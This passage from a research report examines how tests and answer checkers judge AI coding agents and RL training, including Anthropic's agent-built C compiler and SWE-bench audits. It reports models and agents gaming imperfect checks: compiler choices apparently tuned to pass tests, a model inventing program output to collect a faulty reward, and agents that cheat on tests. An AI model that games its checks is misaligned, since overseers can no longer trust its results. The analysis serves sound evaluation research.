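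*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) measured the share of commits (saved sets of changes) that were fixes in one company's project. With Claude Opus, the share was 41.7% for TypeScript and 48.4% for Python. After a switch to a local model, it rose to 63.3% for TypeScript and 86.8% for Python. The paper suggests that the TypeScript compiler caught some of the weaker model's errors before they needed separate fixes. That is plausible, but the gap between the languages was not statistically significant in either period alone, and the two languages may well have been used for different kinds of work.

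### Anthropic's C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes how Carlini had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust, with an existing compiler as one of their checks. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents used 2 billion input tokens and produced 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler could build the Linux 6.9 kernel for three processor families, as well as SQLite, Redis and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large real project.

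Each agent worked in its own container in an endless loop, picking a new task whenever it finished one, and no agent was in charge. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder, so that two agents would not do the same work. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and their output, and wrote that he constantly had to remind himself that the harness was for Claude and not for him.

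A test run that prints thousands of lines pushes more useful text out of the model's context, so the harness printed a few lines and sent the rest to a file. It put the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that a simple search would find both, and it calculated summary statistics in advance. Claude also cannot tell time and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, which let it tell when it had broken something, while different agents got different samples. Sixteen independent 10% samples would together cover about 81% of the tests. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini added stricter automatic checks on every change.

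The kernel needed a different kind of check. The agents could divide a test suite's separate failures among themselves, but the kernel is a single program, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini's harness therefore used GCC as a reference, compiling a random majority of the kernel's files with it and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it broke, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. This let each agent work on a different bug. Some pairs of files failed only in combination, and finding them took a further search.

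A reference implementation is a powerful verifier because it provides an expected result for any input without anyone having to write it down. But it has to exist already, and code that matches it will also match its mistakes.

Carlini himself listed several faults in the compiler. It could not produce compact enough 16-bit code to start Linux on x86 processors, so it called GCC for that step. His demonstration also relied on GCC's assembler and linker, the programs that turn a compiler's output into a finished executable. The compiler's code ran slower than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Anthropic's project description, *Claude's C Compiler*, now lists an assembler and a linker among the compiler's parts.

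An outside test, harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), reports that the compiler processed all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but linking then failed with 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. This test relied on GCC for less of the work than Carlini's demonstration did, which may explain the different result. When built with the compiler, SQLite answered a set of queries correctly but took 2 hours and 6 minutes, compared with 10.3 seconds when built with GCC without optimization.

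That 737-fold slowdown is less representative than it looks, because a single query took 7,432 seconds, about 98% of the total. According to the post, poor use of the processor's registers made each step about four times slower, and this compounded over a billion steps. But making every step four times slower makes the whole query only four times slower, and GCC's version finished the query in 0.047 seconds, far too quickly for a billion steps. More likely, the SQLite that Claude's compiler built was searching in a different and much slower way, perhaps because of a compiler bug that left the answers unchanged. A check that compares only answers would not detect the slower search. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran tested another program, a Turing machine simulator, and measured code 2.76 times slower than GCC's optimized output and 12% faster than GCC's unoptimized output.

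In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the Clang compiler, called the project a milestone but thought that several design choices were aimed at passing tests. Lattner noted that the compiler hard-coded what its tests needed from the system's header files (the shared declarations that C programs include) and expected it to generalize poorly. Soon after the release, a user reported that the "Hello world" example from the project's instructions failed on fresh Linux installations because the compiler could not find two standard headers.

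The best evidence on how well Claude's compiler generalizes comes from random testing. Regehr's research group makes two tools that generate C programs to expose compiler bugs. Regehr (2026) started from a report that Claude's compiler had silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr reduced each failure to a few lines and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fix it, with GCC and LLVM available as references. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 programs from each tool produced no more failures. Codex went badly wrong once, on a program whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined, which means correct compilers may produce different results.

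This is better than Lattner's prediction would suggest, at least for the part of C that the tools generate. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the compiler was so specialized to its original tests that it couldn't be repaired. He still judged the bugs to be basic ones that a serious compiler would not contain, and he did not think the result was useful to production compiler developers, even as a prototype.

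Critics also questioned how independent the work was. Carlini called it a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access. In a forum thread posted by beardyw, one commenter claimed the agents had the source code of several C compilers in their working directory as test material, and that their compiler matched one of these, chibicc, in about 30 unusual cases. Another replied that a compiler written in Rust needs a substantially different structure from one written in C, so the agents could not simply have copied. Lattner thought Claude had effectively translated large parts of GCC and LLVM from its training data. He called it ridiculous to object to this, since he had learned from GCC himself while building Clang.

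Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found another fault in the compiler, which accepts many programs that the C standard requires it to flag, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole data structures or declare the same variable twice in one scope. An agent that used it to check C code would get false passes that GCC would not give. Neither building the kernel nor comparing the result with GCC's could have exposed this fault, because the kernel's code is valid. Finding it requires tests made of invalid programs, and the post points to a free collection that covers the 80 sections of the standard with rules on what a compiler must flag.

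## How well do unit tests separate right code from wrong?

Unit tests run the code, so they can catch faults that a compiler misses, such as the speed function that divides time by distance. But a test suite only samples a program's behaviour. If a bug affects one input in 10,000 and the tests use 1,000 random inputs, the chance that every test passes is (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 90%. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests* gives this calculation and describes a real bug in Java's binary search. The code added two list positions to find their midpoint, and in a very long list the sum exceeded the largest number the integer type could hold. The bug went unnoticed for nearly a decade because no test used a long enough list.

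Programmers usually choose test inputs deliberately, and one well-chosen input can expose a bug that thousands of random ones would miss. How much passing the tests shows about the code therefore depends on which bugs the test writer was trying to catch.

### Tests written for one patch

SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents, gives an agent a bug report from an open-source project and grades its patch (its set of edits) with the tests from the original human fix. Some of these tests must fail before the patch and pass after it. Others must pass both before and after, which helps show that the patch broke nothing else. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, such tests can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not every possible solution.

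*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, and found both false fails, where tests reject right code, and false passes, where they accept wrong code. One false fail came from a task in the vuls project, where the instructions were to fall back to the name of an application's directory. Two agent set-ups did this and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the human patch removed the ending. The instructions didn't mention this step. A false pass was possible in a task from the flipt project, where the agent had to add a cache. The tests covered only what happens when the cache returns an error, so a read function that always returns false and a write function that does nothing would pass.

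Tests that require unstated details are common. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description does not mention. A solution that uses any other name fails before any test runs. Another task came from a patch that fixed three problems in SymPy, a mathematics library. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

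Some tests also pass on one run and fail on another with the same code. If a suite has 200 tests and each fails by accident once in 1,000 runs, a correct patch will fail the suite 18% of the time. Dan and colleagues found that one test runner started up to 128 processes for small test files, crashed and reported that it had run no tests. They dropped 16 tasks that graded a whole test file as one item, since a correct patch would fail if any test in the file failed by accident. In group-relative training, if all eight attempts in a group are correct and one fails by accident, that attempt gets the strongest downward push possible in a group of eight.

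Running the tests again exposes many of these accidents. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, reran tests whose results varied and counted a rejection only when the failure was stable. This doesn't help when the correct output varies. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, describes a task to train word2vec, a model that represents words as lists of numbers. Across 25 runs, the word "king" ranked anywhere from 1st to 40th among the answers to a standard analogy. Requiring a top-10 rank would reject some sound models, while allowing any rank up to 75 might accept poor ones. Bercovich never found a version of the test that seemed satisfactory.

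### How many accepted attempts are right?

The share of accepted attempts that are right depends on the agent as well as the tests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, and the test suite accepts all the right ones plus 5% of the wrong ones.

| Right attempts | Right attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Share of accepted attempts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 25 | 95% |
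| 100 | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 49.5 | 17% |

The tests have the same error rates in every row. When only 1% of attempts are right, the suite would have to accept no more than about 0.45% of wrong attempts to bring the share of accepted attempts that are right back to 69%.

*HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured precision, the share of passing programs that are right, for TACO, an older set of programming-contest problems with tests. The true verdicts came from the contests' official tests and judging sites. Among programs that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote and that passed TACO's tests, 96% were right on the easiest problems but only 18% on the hardest. For GPT-4o's programs, precision on the hardest problems was 63%.

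The share of attempts that were correct probably explains much of this, but the kind of mistake matters too. Small tests rarely expose slowness, and 30.0% of language models' wrong programs failed because they were too slow, compared with 14.9% of people's.

### Repairing HumanEval and SWE-bench

Researchers have repaired the main coding benchmarks several times. HumanEval+ added many more tests to HumanEval, a 2021 set of problems that each ask for one function. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests* reports that the added tests rejected about a third of the solutions that had passed the original ones.

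Annotators cut SWE-bench's original 2,294 tasks to a set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified, by screening out unclear descriptions and unfair tests. Another audit, SWE-Bench+, judged 55% of the successful solutions it examined to be suspicious, though *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that it covered only one pairing of agent and model. UTBoost then used a language model to write extra tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that this work found 36 tasks with too few tests and 345 patches that had wrongly passed. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests* gives a lower count of 92 wrong patches and says they had raised leaderboard scores by 6 to 7 points.

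Adding tests can create the opposite error, in which correct code fails. A later project, SWE-ABS, generated tests using the human patch as a guide and put deliberate mistakes in the code to see whether the tests caught them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which the new tests depended on particular behaviour of the human patch. The team revised or removed these tests, and the final suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before (20%). Some of those rejected patches may still be correct, since the team checked only 100 of them by hand.

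Tests that reject correct code matter more as agents improve, because faulty tasks cause a growing share of the failures that remain. OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. It found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. The tests for 35.5% enforced particular implementation details. These rates apply to tasks chosen because a strong model struggled with them, but even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

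OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro. An automated review with a final human judgement found 27.4% of its 731 tasks broken, and a separate review by five software engineers per task found 34.1% broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

The most recent audit is by Dan and colleagues, published in October 2026. They repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642.

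| Defect | Repaired | Dropped | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | False fail |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | False fail |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | False pass |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Task too easy |
| Fault in the grading set-up | 228 | 19 | False fail |
| Other | 15 | 6 | – |

Of the 480 tasks (66%) that were changed, not all were badly broken. For 223 of them, the only specific change was to the grading files, often to run just the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. The first four rows, which cover faults in the instructions or tests, add up to 212 tasks, or 29%. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two audits counted differently.

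Claude Opus 5 solves all but four tasks (99.4%) in the repaired benchmark, which is good evidence that few false fails remain. Dan and colleagues also tested each instruction they had edited because of the audits. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human patch, wrote a solution from the edited instruction, and they kept the edit only if that solution passed. They had no equivalent check for false passes. The engineers dropped the poorly tested tasks they found and wrote almost no new tests, so some of the solutions counted in the 99.4% may still be wrong.

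### Tests that agents write themselves

Outside benchmarks, an agent often has no hidden tests to satisfy and writes its own. Lu and colleagues measured how well such tests work on 619 tasks, using 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches collected from coding agents. A generated test is usually expected to fail on the original code and pass on the human patch. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests did this on 59% of tasks, but they also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one on only 9%.

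On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of incorrect patches, the highest rate of any agent, but accepted only 50.2% of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.1% of incorrect patches and accepted 76.5% of correct ones. One task involved a bug that stopped the Caddy web server from starting when a setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, and required an error for an empty setting, which they don't. The bug report mentions neither requirement.

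This shows a limit of the study, because Lu and colleagues count a patch as correct if it passes the official tests. They removed tasks whose official tests looked weak or too closely tied to one solution, but some of the disagreements are probably still due to flaws in the official tests. Even so, the results suggest that an agent shouldn't rewrite its code just because one of its own tests fails, since the test may well be wrong.

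Imperfect tests can still help choose among attempts, especially alongside a soft verifier. In *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, Jain (2026) had an agent make 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. Choosing with generated tests solved 43.7% of tasks, and choosing with a soft verifier, a model that scored attempts without running them, solved 42.8%. Combining the two solved 51.0%, which suggests that they make different mistakes.

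### Bugs that a formal specification can catch

*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests* examines six real bugs from projects in SWE-bench. In each case, the faulty code had passed the project's own tests, but a specification in Lean distinguishes it from the later fix.

One bug was in SymPy's generator of derangements, which are rearrangements of a list that leave no item in its original position. The code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. Given [1, 0], it accepted the unchanged list as a derangement because [1, 0] differs from the sorted copy, [0, 1], at every position. The code worked correctly on sorted lists. The Lean specification requires that, for any list, every accepted candidate differ from that list at every position. The fixed code meets this requirement, and [1, 0] is a counterexample for the old code.

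The six specifications have a median length of 28 lines, so they take little effort to write once someone understands the bug. But people wrote them after the bug reports had explained what was wrong, and chose these six from about twenty attempts. The derangement specification is also deliberately partial, and code that rejected every candidate would satisfy it. A single ordinary test on an unsorted list would also have caught the bug. The examples show that a formal specification can express what the tests missed, but not that anyone would have thought to write one before the bug was reported.

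The same work also tried to prove new code correct. On Verina, a set of 189 small Lean tasks, 15% of Claude Opus 4.6's programs passed the tests and came with a proof of correctness. Another 60% passed the tests, but the model could prove them neither right nor wrong in 50 attempts each way. It proved none of the programs that passed the tests wrong. According to the paper, most of the undecided programs are probably correct, so the 60% measures how often the model failed to find a proof and is weak evidence of how often tests accept wrong code. Whether a theorem expresses what its author meant is a separate problem, discussed later.

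### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

A patch can do what was asked and still be unusable in a real project. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this in August 2025 using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found that none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. Of these, one lacked core functionality, three had inadequate documentation and all four included too few tests of their own. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

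That study was small, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improved on both points. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had merged, without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which means a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

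After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score, and they would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Only some of these patches are false passes in the sense used here. The maintainers rejected some because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to check. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be quite different for the agents of late 2026.

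In METR's study, maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks and judged that the tests had rejected valid work in only one. This is compatible with OpenAI's much higher figure, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and bad tests are more common among such tasks.

### Making better tests

Many automated tools find bugs by running a program on many inputs and watching for crashes or other failures that would be wrong in any program. Logic bugs seldom cause such failures. An online shop that accepts the same discount code twice keeps running normally, and the result is wrong only because of a rule that may not appear in the code. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) tested four ways of using language models to find both known and new logic bugs, and found that the simplest methods worked best. A model that reads code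 and flags a possible broken rule is a soft verifier. Once someone has confirmed the rule, a test can check every later version against it.

Property-based testing is a way to write such rules down. The programmer states a property that must hold for every input, and the software generates inputs and looks for one that breaks it. For the sorting function, the property can be the same full specification that a Lean proof would use. Whether the test catches a bug depends as much on the inputs as on the property. If the software generates lists of 10 whole numbers between 0 and 99, about 37% of the lists contain a repeated value, so ten lists have a 99% chance of exposing the function that drops repeats. If the numbers ranged up to a billion, there would be only about a 4% chance that any of a million lists contained a repeat.

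*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that finds properties by itself, which was run on 100 Python packages. Anthropic explains that the agent reads type annotations, documentation, function names and comments, then writes tests for Hypothesis, a Python tool for property-based testing. Property-based tests then take much less effort to write, but if the agent misreads a property, the resulting test will reject correct code.

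Another approach is to compare the program with one known to be right, as Carlini did with GCC. matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, recommends writing a fast version of an algorithm and a slow, simple one, and checking that they agree. The post uses random inputs to look for a bug in an older version of Rust's library for matching text patterns. Given the pattern `.abb|b` and the text "zabb", the library returned "b" instead of the whole text. The random tester found a different bug first and then this one. matklad already knew which bug to look for, and admits that this makes the result weak evidence for the method. When a random tester misses a bug, matklad advises improving the tester before fixing the bug, so that it can catch related bugs too.

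He and colleagues combine these ideas to make tests for programming contests. A language model writes a few small inputs directly, but it is bad at writing large valid ones, so it writes programs to generate those. Some programs produce random inputs within the problem's limits, and others produce inputs for each kind of answer, such as "yes" and "no". For the adversarial cases, the model first describes plausible but flawed solutions, then writes generators for inputs that would make them fail.

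In an example from He and colleagues, a contestant gets a row of up to 100,000 squares with different heights and must find the longest run of steps to the right that never goes up. A simple solution starts at every square and walks as far as it can. On random heights, most walks are short, so the program is fast. If the heights only decrease, every walk reaches the end of the row, and the program takes up to about 5 billion steps. Only the adversarial generator produced this input.

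To get the right outputs, He and colleagues use up to eight human-written solutions. They keep a problem's tests only if two of these solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The method therefore needs trusted solutions, which exist for most contest problems but not for most ordinary software. It cost about $0.23 per problem and produced HardTests, a set of 26,600 problems.

Of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs that passed HardTests, 79% were right, compared with 61% of those that passed TACO's tests. HardTests also accepted more of the right programs (92% against 79%). On the hardest problems, 56% of the programs that passed HardTests were right, compared with 18% for TACO, but that still left 44% wrong. For human-written programs, the share of accepted programs that were right was slightly lower with HardTests than with TACO (79% against 81%), though HardTests still accepted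 many more of the right ones.

He et al. then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, twice on the same set of about 5,000 problems, changing only the tests that set the reward. They evaluated both versions on 105 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts is right.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
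|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The older tests slightly lowered pass@1, so training on them was arguably worse than not training at all. But the evaluation used only 105 problems, so the gain in pass@10 from HardTests is about nine problems, and the differences in pass@1 are one or two. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning the model on solutions that passed HardTests also gave a higher pass@10 (60.0%) than fine-tuning it on solutions that failed (54.9%), although both lowered pass@1.

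When a task has no trusted solution to compare against, much depends on the person who writes the tests. Bercovich's guidance from April 2026 draws on reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench, and its main rule is to test outcomes rather than implementations. One submitted task asked the agent to set file permissions so that only certain people could perform certain operations. Some of its tests tried the operations, but others inspected the permission settings and might have rejected different settings that worked equally well. Bercovich also objects to tests that check for a particular software library when the task never asked for it.

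The instructions should be complete enough that anyone who follows them will pass the tests, but otherwise short, because each extra detail is something the tests might fail to check. Where the tests in SWE-Bench Pro required something unstated, Dan and colleagues usually added it to the instructions. That makes sense when maintainers want to keep an existing benchmark's tests. For a new task, it is better to remove the unnecessary requirement from the tests.

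Bercovich also recommends checking whether the task writer's own solution relies on facts the agent can't discover. It may do so if it goes straight to the answer without running any commands that would reveal the problem. Task writers should then run several capable agents and read the failed attempts to decide whether the agent or a flaw in the task caused each failure. They should also try to pass the tests by cheating, which agents sometimes do, as a later section describes.

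## When can a labelled dataset serve as a checker?

Labels can check an agent's work in two ways. If the agent gives answers, the harness can use the labels as an answer key and mark each answer right or wrong. If the agent builds something, such as a program that sorts medical scans, the harness can score it on a held-out set, which is a set of labelled examples the agent has not seen. That score estimates how often the program will be right on new cases.

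### Matching an answer to the key

A script that only compares text rejects 1/2 when the labelled answer is 0.5. A symbolic matcher reads both answers as mathematical expressions, subtracts one from the other and accepts if the difference simplifies to zero. It therefore accepts 1/2 for 0.5 and 2√2 for √8. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a problem whose answer is a list of four number pairs. A strict matcher rejected a response that put each pair in its own box, but a symbolic matcher accepted it.

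Symbolic matching can also accept wrong answers. If the question is to write 12/36 in lowest terms, a purely symbolic matcher accepts 12/36 because it equals 1/3. It also misses context such as units, which *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) names as one difficulty. A matcher needs a separate rule to treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as the same answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, that paper found that rule-based matchers accepted 86–93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were right.

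Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured false fails without anyone having to judge the answers. Xin rewrote right answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection must be an error. The last column below excludes rewrites that changed only spaces or punctuation, which were about half of the total.

| Matcher | Equivalent answers accepted | Accepted, without spacing and punctuation changes |
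|---|---|---|
| Text clean-up, then exact comparison | 95.2% | 95% |
| Exact text, then numbers, then symbols | 87.3% | 79% |
| math-verify library, default setting | 79.9% | 97% |
| math-verify library, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 62% |

The default math-verify setting moves from third place to first, so the ranking depends heavily on which rewrites the test includes. Real models don't produce these variations in equal numbers, and Xin doesn't estimate the effect on any model's score. But the most common fault is easy to fix, because a harness can remove stray spaces and a final full stop before it compares answers. It can also test the matcher on the key's own answers first. Xin cites a widely used harness that accepted only about 94% of its own right answers.

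The second matcher in the table also produced false passes. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. Of the answers that were off by one, it therefore accepted all those where the right answer was 10,000 or more and rejected the rest. But if a question asks how many ways some guests can be seated and the right answer is 10,000, then 10,001 is wrong.

Rule-based matchers rarely accept wrong answers in mathematics, so a second check can focus on the answers they reject. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. Using a small language model to recheck only the rejected answers raised the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The developers did not report how many wrong answers the small model accepted.

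### Wrong answers in the key

A checker that compares answers with the key perfectly will still repeat the key's mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. Keys tend to be less accurate for harder questions. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in the very difficult benchmark Humanity's Last Exam had official answers that conflicted with published research. If 10% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, an agent that is always right scores 90%, and an agent that scores 95% must be giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

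In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked a mathematics dataset that earlier researchers had deliberately filled with wrong labels, taken from a model's failed answers. In a first sample of 20, eight of these labels were right. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every acceptable answer to each problem, compared the labels with those lists, and used another language model to catch equivalent answers in unusual formats. They had to remove 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels. Some had been counted as wrong because the problem had several right answers and the answer key listed only one, and others because the answer-matching program had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

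They also reviewed 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in ordinary English with database queries, and changed 372 of them (62%). One person proposed each correction and another checked it. These questions are hard to label because English is often ambiguous and the right query depends on how the database stores its data.

### What errors do to training

Let r be the true reward for a response, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let a be the false-pass rate and b the false-fail rate. A right response earns 1 − b on average and a wrong response earns a, so

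expected observed reward = a + (1 − a − b) · r

If a checker accepts a fraction a = 0.05 of wrong responses and rejects a fraction b = 0.30 of right ones, and acceptance gives a reward of 1 and rejection 0, the average reward is 0.70 for a right response and 0.05 for a wrong one. The gap is 0.65, compared with 1 for a checker that makes no errors. Group-relative training subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant a, so 65% of the signal remains. If a + b = 1, right and wrong responses get the same average reward and the verdict contains no information. If a + b is more than 1, training favours wrong responses.

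The standard method then divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, which the errors have also changed. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that the remaining signal is then

(1 − a − b) · (standard deviation of true rewards) / (standard deviation of observed rewards)

If a share p of attempts is right, the true standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The share that passes is m = a + (1 − a − b)p, and the observed standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)). For a = 0.05 and b = 0.30 this gives:

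| Attempts that are right | Attempts that pass | Signal left without dividing | Signal left after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 11.5% | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 37.5% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 63.5% | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 99% | 69.4% | 0.65 | 0.14 |

When the verifier makes no errors, dividing by a small standard deviation gives a rare success a large effect on training. Errors increase the standard deviation, which reduces that effect. If the two error rates were swapped, so that 30% of wrong attempts passed, the signal in the top row would fall from 0.28 to 0.14. On hard tasks, false passes therefore also harm training more than false fails. Gupta and Joshi report a coding experiment consistent with this. With 1 − a − b fixed at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 without errors.

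All of this assumes that errors are random among right responses and among wrong ones. In most experiments that flip verdicts at random, models still learn, but how much they lose varies. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with no flips, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. El Mansouri and colleagues found larger losses for some models. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 24.9% on the MATH benchmark, but Llama-3.2-3B barely changed.

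One reason for the disagreement is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Label errors shrink the reward signal but not the penalty, so the trained model stays closer to the starting model. A fixed number of training steps has a similar effect, because errors slow learning and training ends before the model can reach the same point.

El Mansouri and colleagues propose correcting each observed reward by subtracting a and dividing by 1 − a − b, which makes it equal the true reward on average. In the variant of group-relative training that does not divide by the standard deviation, this correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on GSM8K from 62.2% to 68.3% at the same error rates, compared with 74.3% with no errors. Subtracting the group's mean already removes a in this variant, so the correction only makes the reward larger relative to the penalty. In the standard method, dividing by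 the standard deviation cancels any rescaling, so the correction has no effect unless the divisor is also corrected. Both versions require an estimate of the error rates.

### Errors tied to a kind of answer

Real matchers fail on particular formats rather than at random, and a model can learn to produce or avoid those formats. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by deliberately adding faults to a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose correct answers a program can compute.

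| Fault in the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Fails right answers in a common mathematical format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Passes wrong answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Passes anything containing "python" | Collapses |

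False fails did limited damage because the model could change its answer format without changing its arithmetic. In a more extreme test, the verifier failed every right answer written in English, and Gupta and Joshi note that the model began answering in Chinese. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every wrong answer was passing by about step 50. Nearly all attempts in a group then earned the same reward, which left little difference between them for the model to learn from. The matcher that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 has the same kind of fault, but its tolerance is narrow and affects only large numbers.

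The two trigger words had different effects because they led to different habits. A model rewarded for "Certainly" started with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained without the fault. The error rate at the start of training did not predict which would happen, and Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse even when false passes were very rare at first. A developer who measures a matcher on a fixed sample of answers can easily miss such a fault, and should measure it again on what the model writes later in training.

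A wrong label is also a systematic error, because on every attempt at that question, right answers fail and one particular wrong answer passes. If the model never gives that wrong answer, though, every attempt fails and the question has no effect on training. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that uses the model's own most common answer as the label. At the start of training, only 37% of these labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong label and so were still marked wrong.

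Zhu and Kang tested the harmful case, in which the wrong labels are mistakes the model tends to make. After they removed the labels that were right, a model trained on the remaining wrong ones scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean labels, and no better than one rewarded merely for putting its answer in a box. Replacing a tenth of the labels with wrong ones lowered scores by only 1.5 points on average across the benchmarks. When half the labels were wrong, five modified training methods, including one designed to correct for noise, gave no real improvement over the standard one. On database queries, where the labelling errors were made by people, training on the original BIRD examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. These results suggest that correcting labels, though slow, helps more than using a more sophisticated training method.

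### Models that improve on random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-flip rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, from a baseline of 49.4%. The formula predicts no learning in this case, because a coin flip passes half of the right responses and half of the wrong ones (a = b = 0.5). True rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, and rewards for matching wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse when trained with the coin-flip and wrong-answer rewards.

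Their explanation starts from the Qwen model writing Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. This increase can explain only part of the gain, because if every answer had used code and such answers had stayed as accurate, the score would have risen by 11.5 points, to 60.9%.

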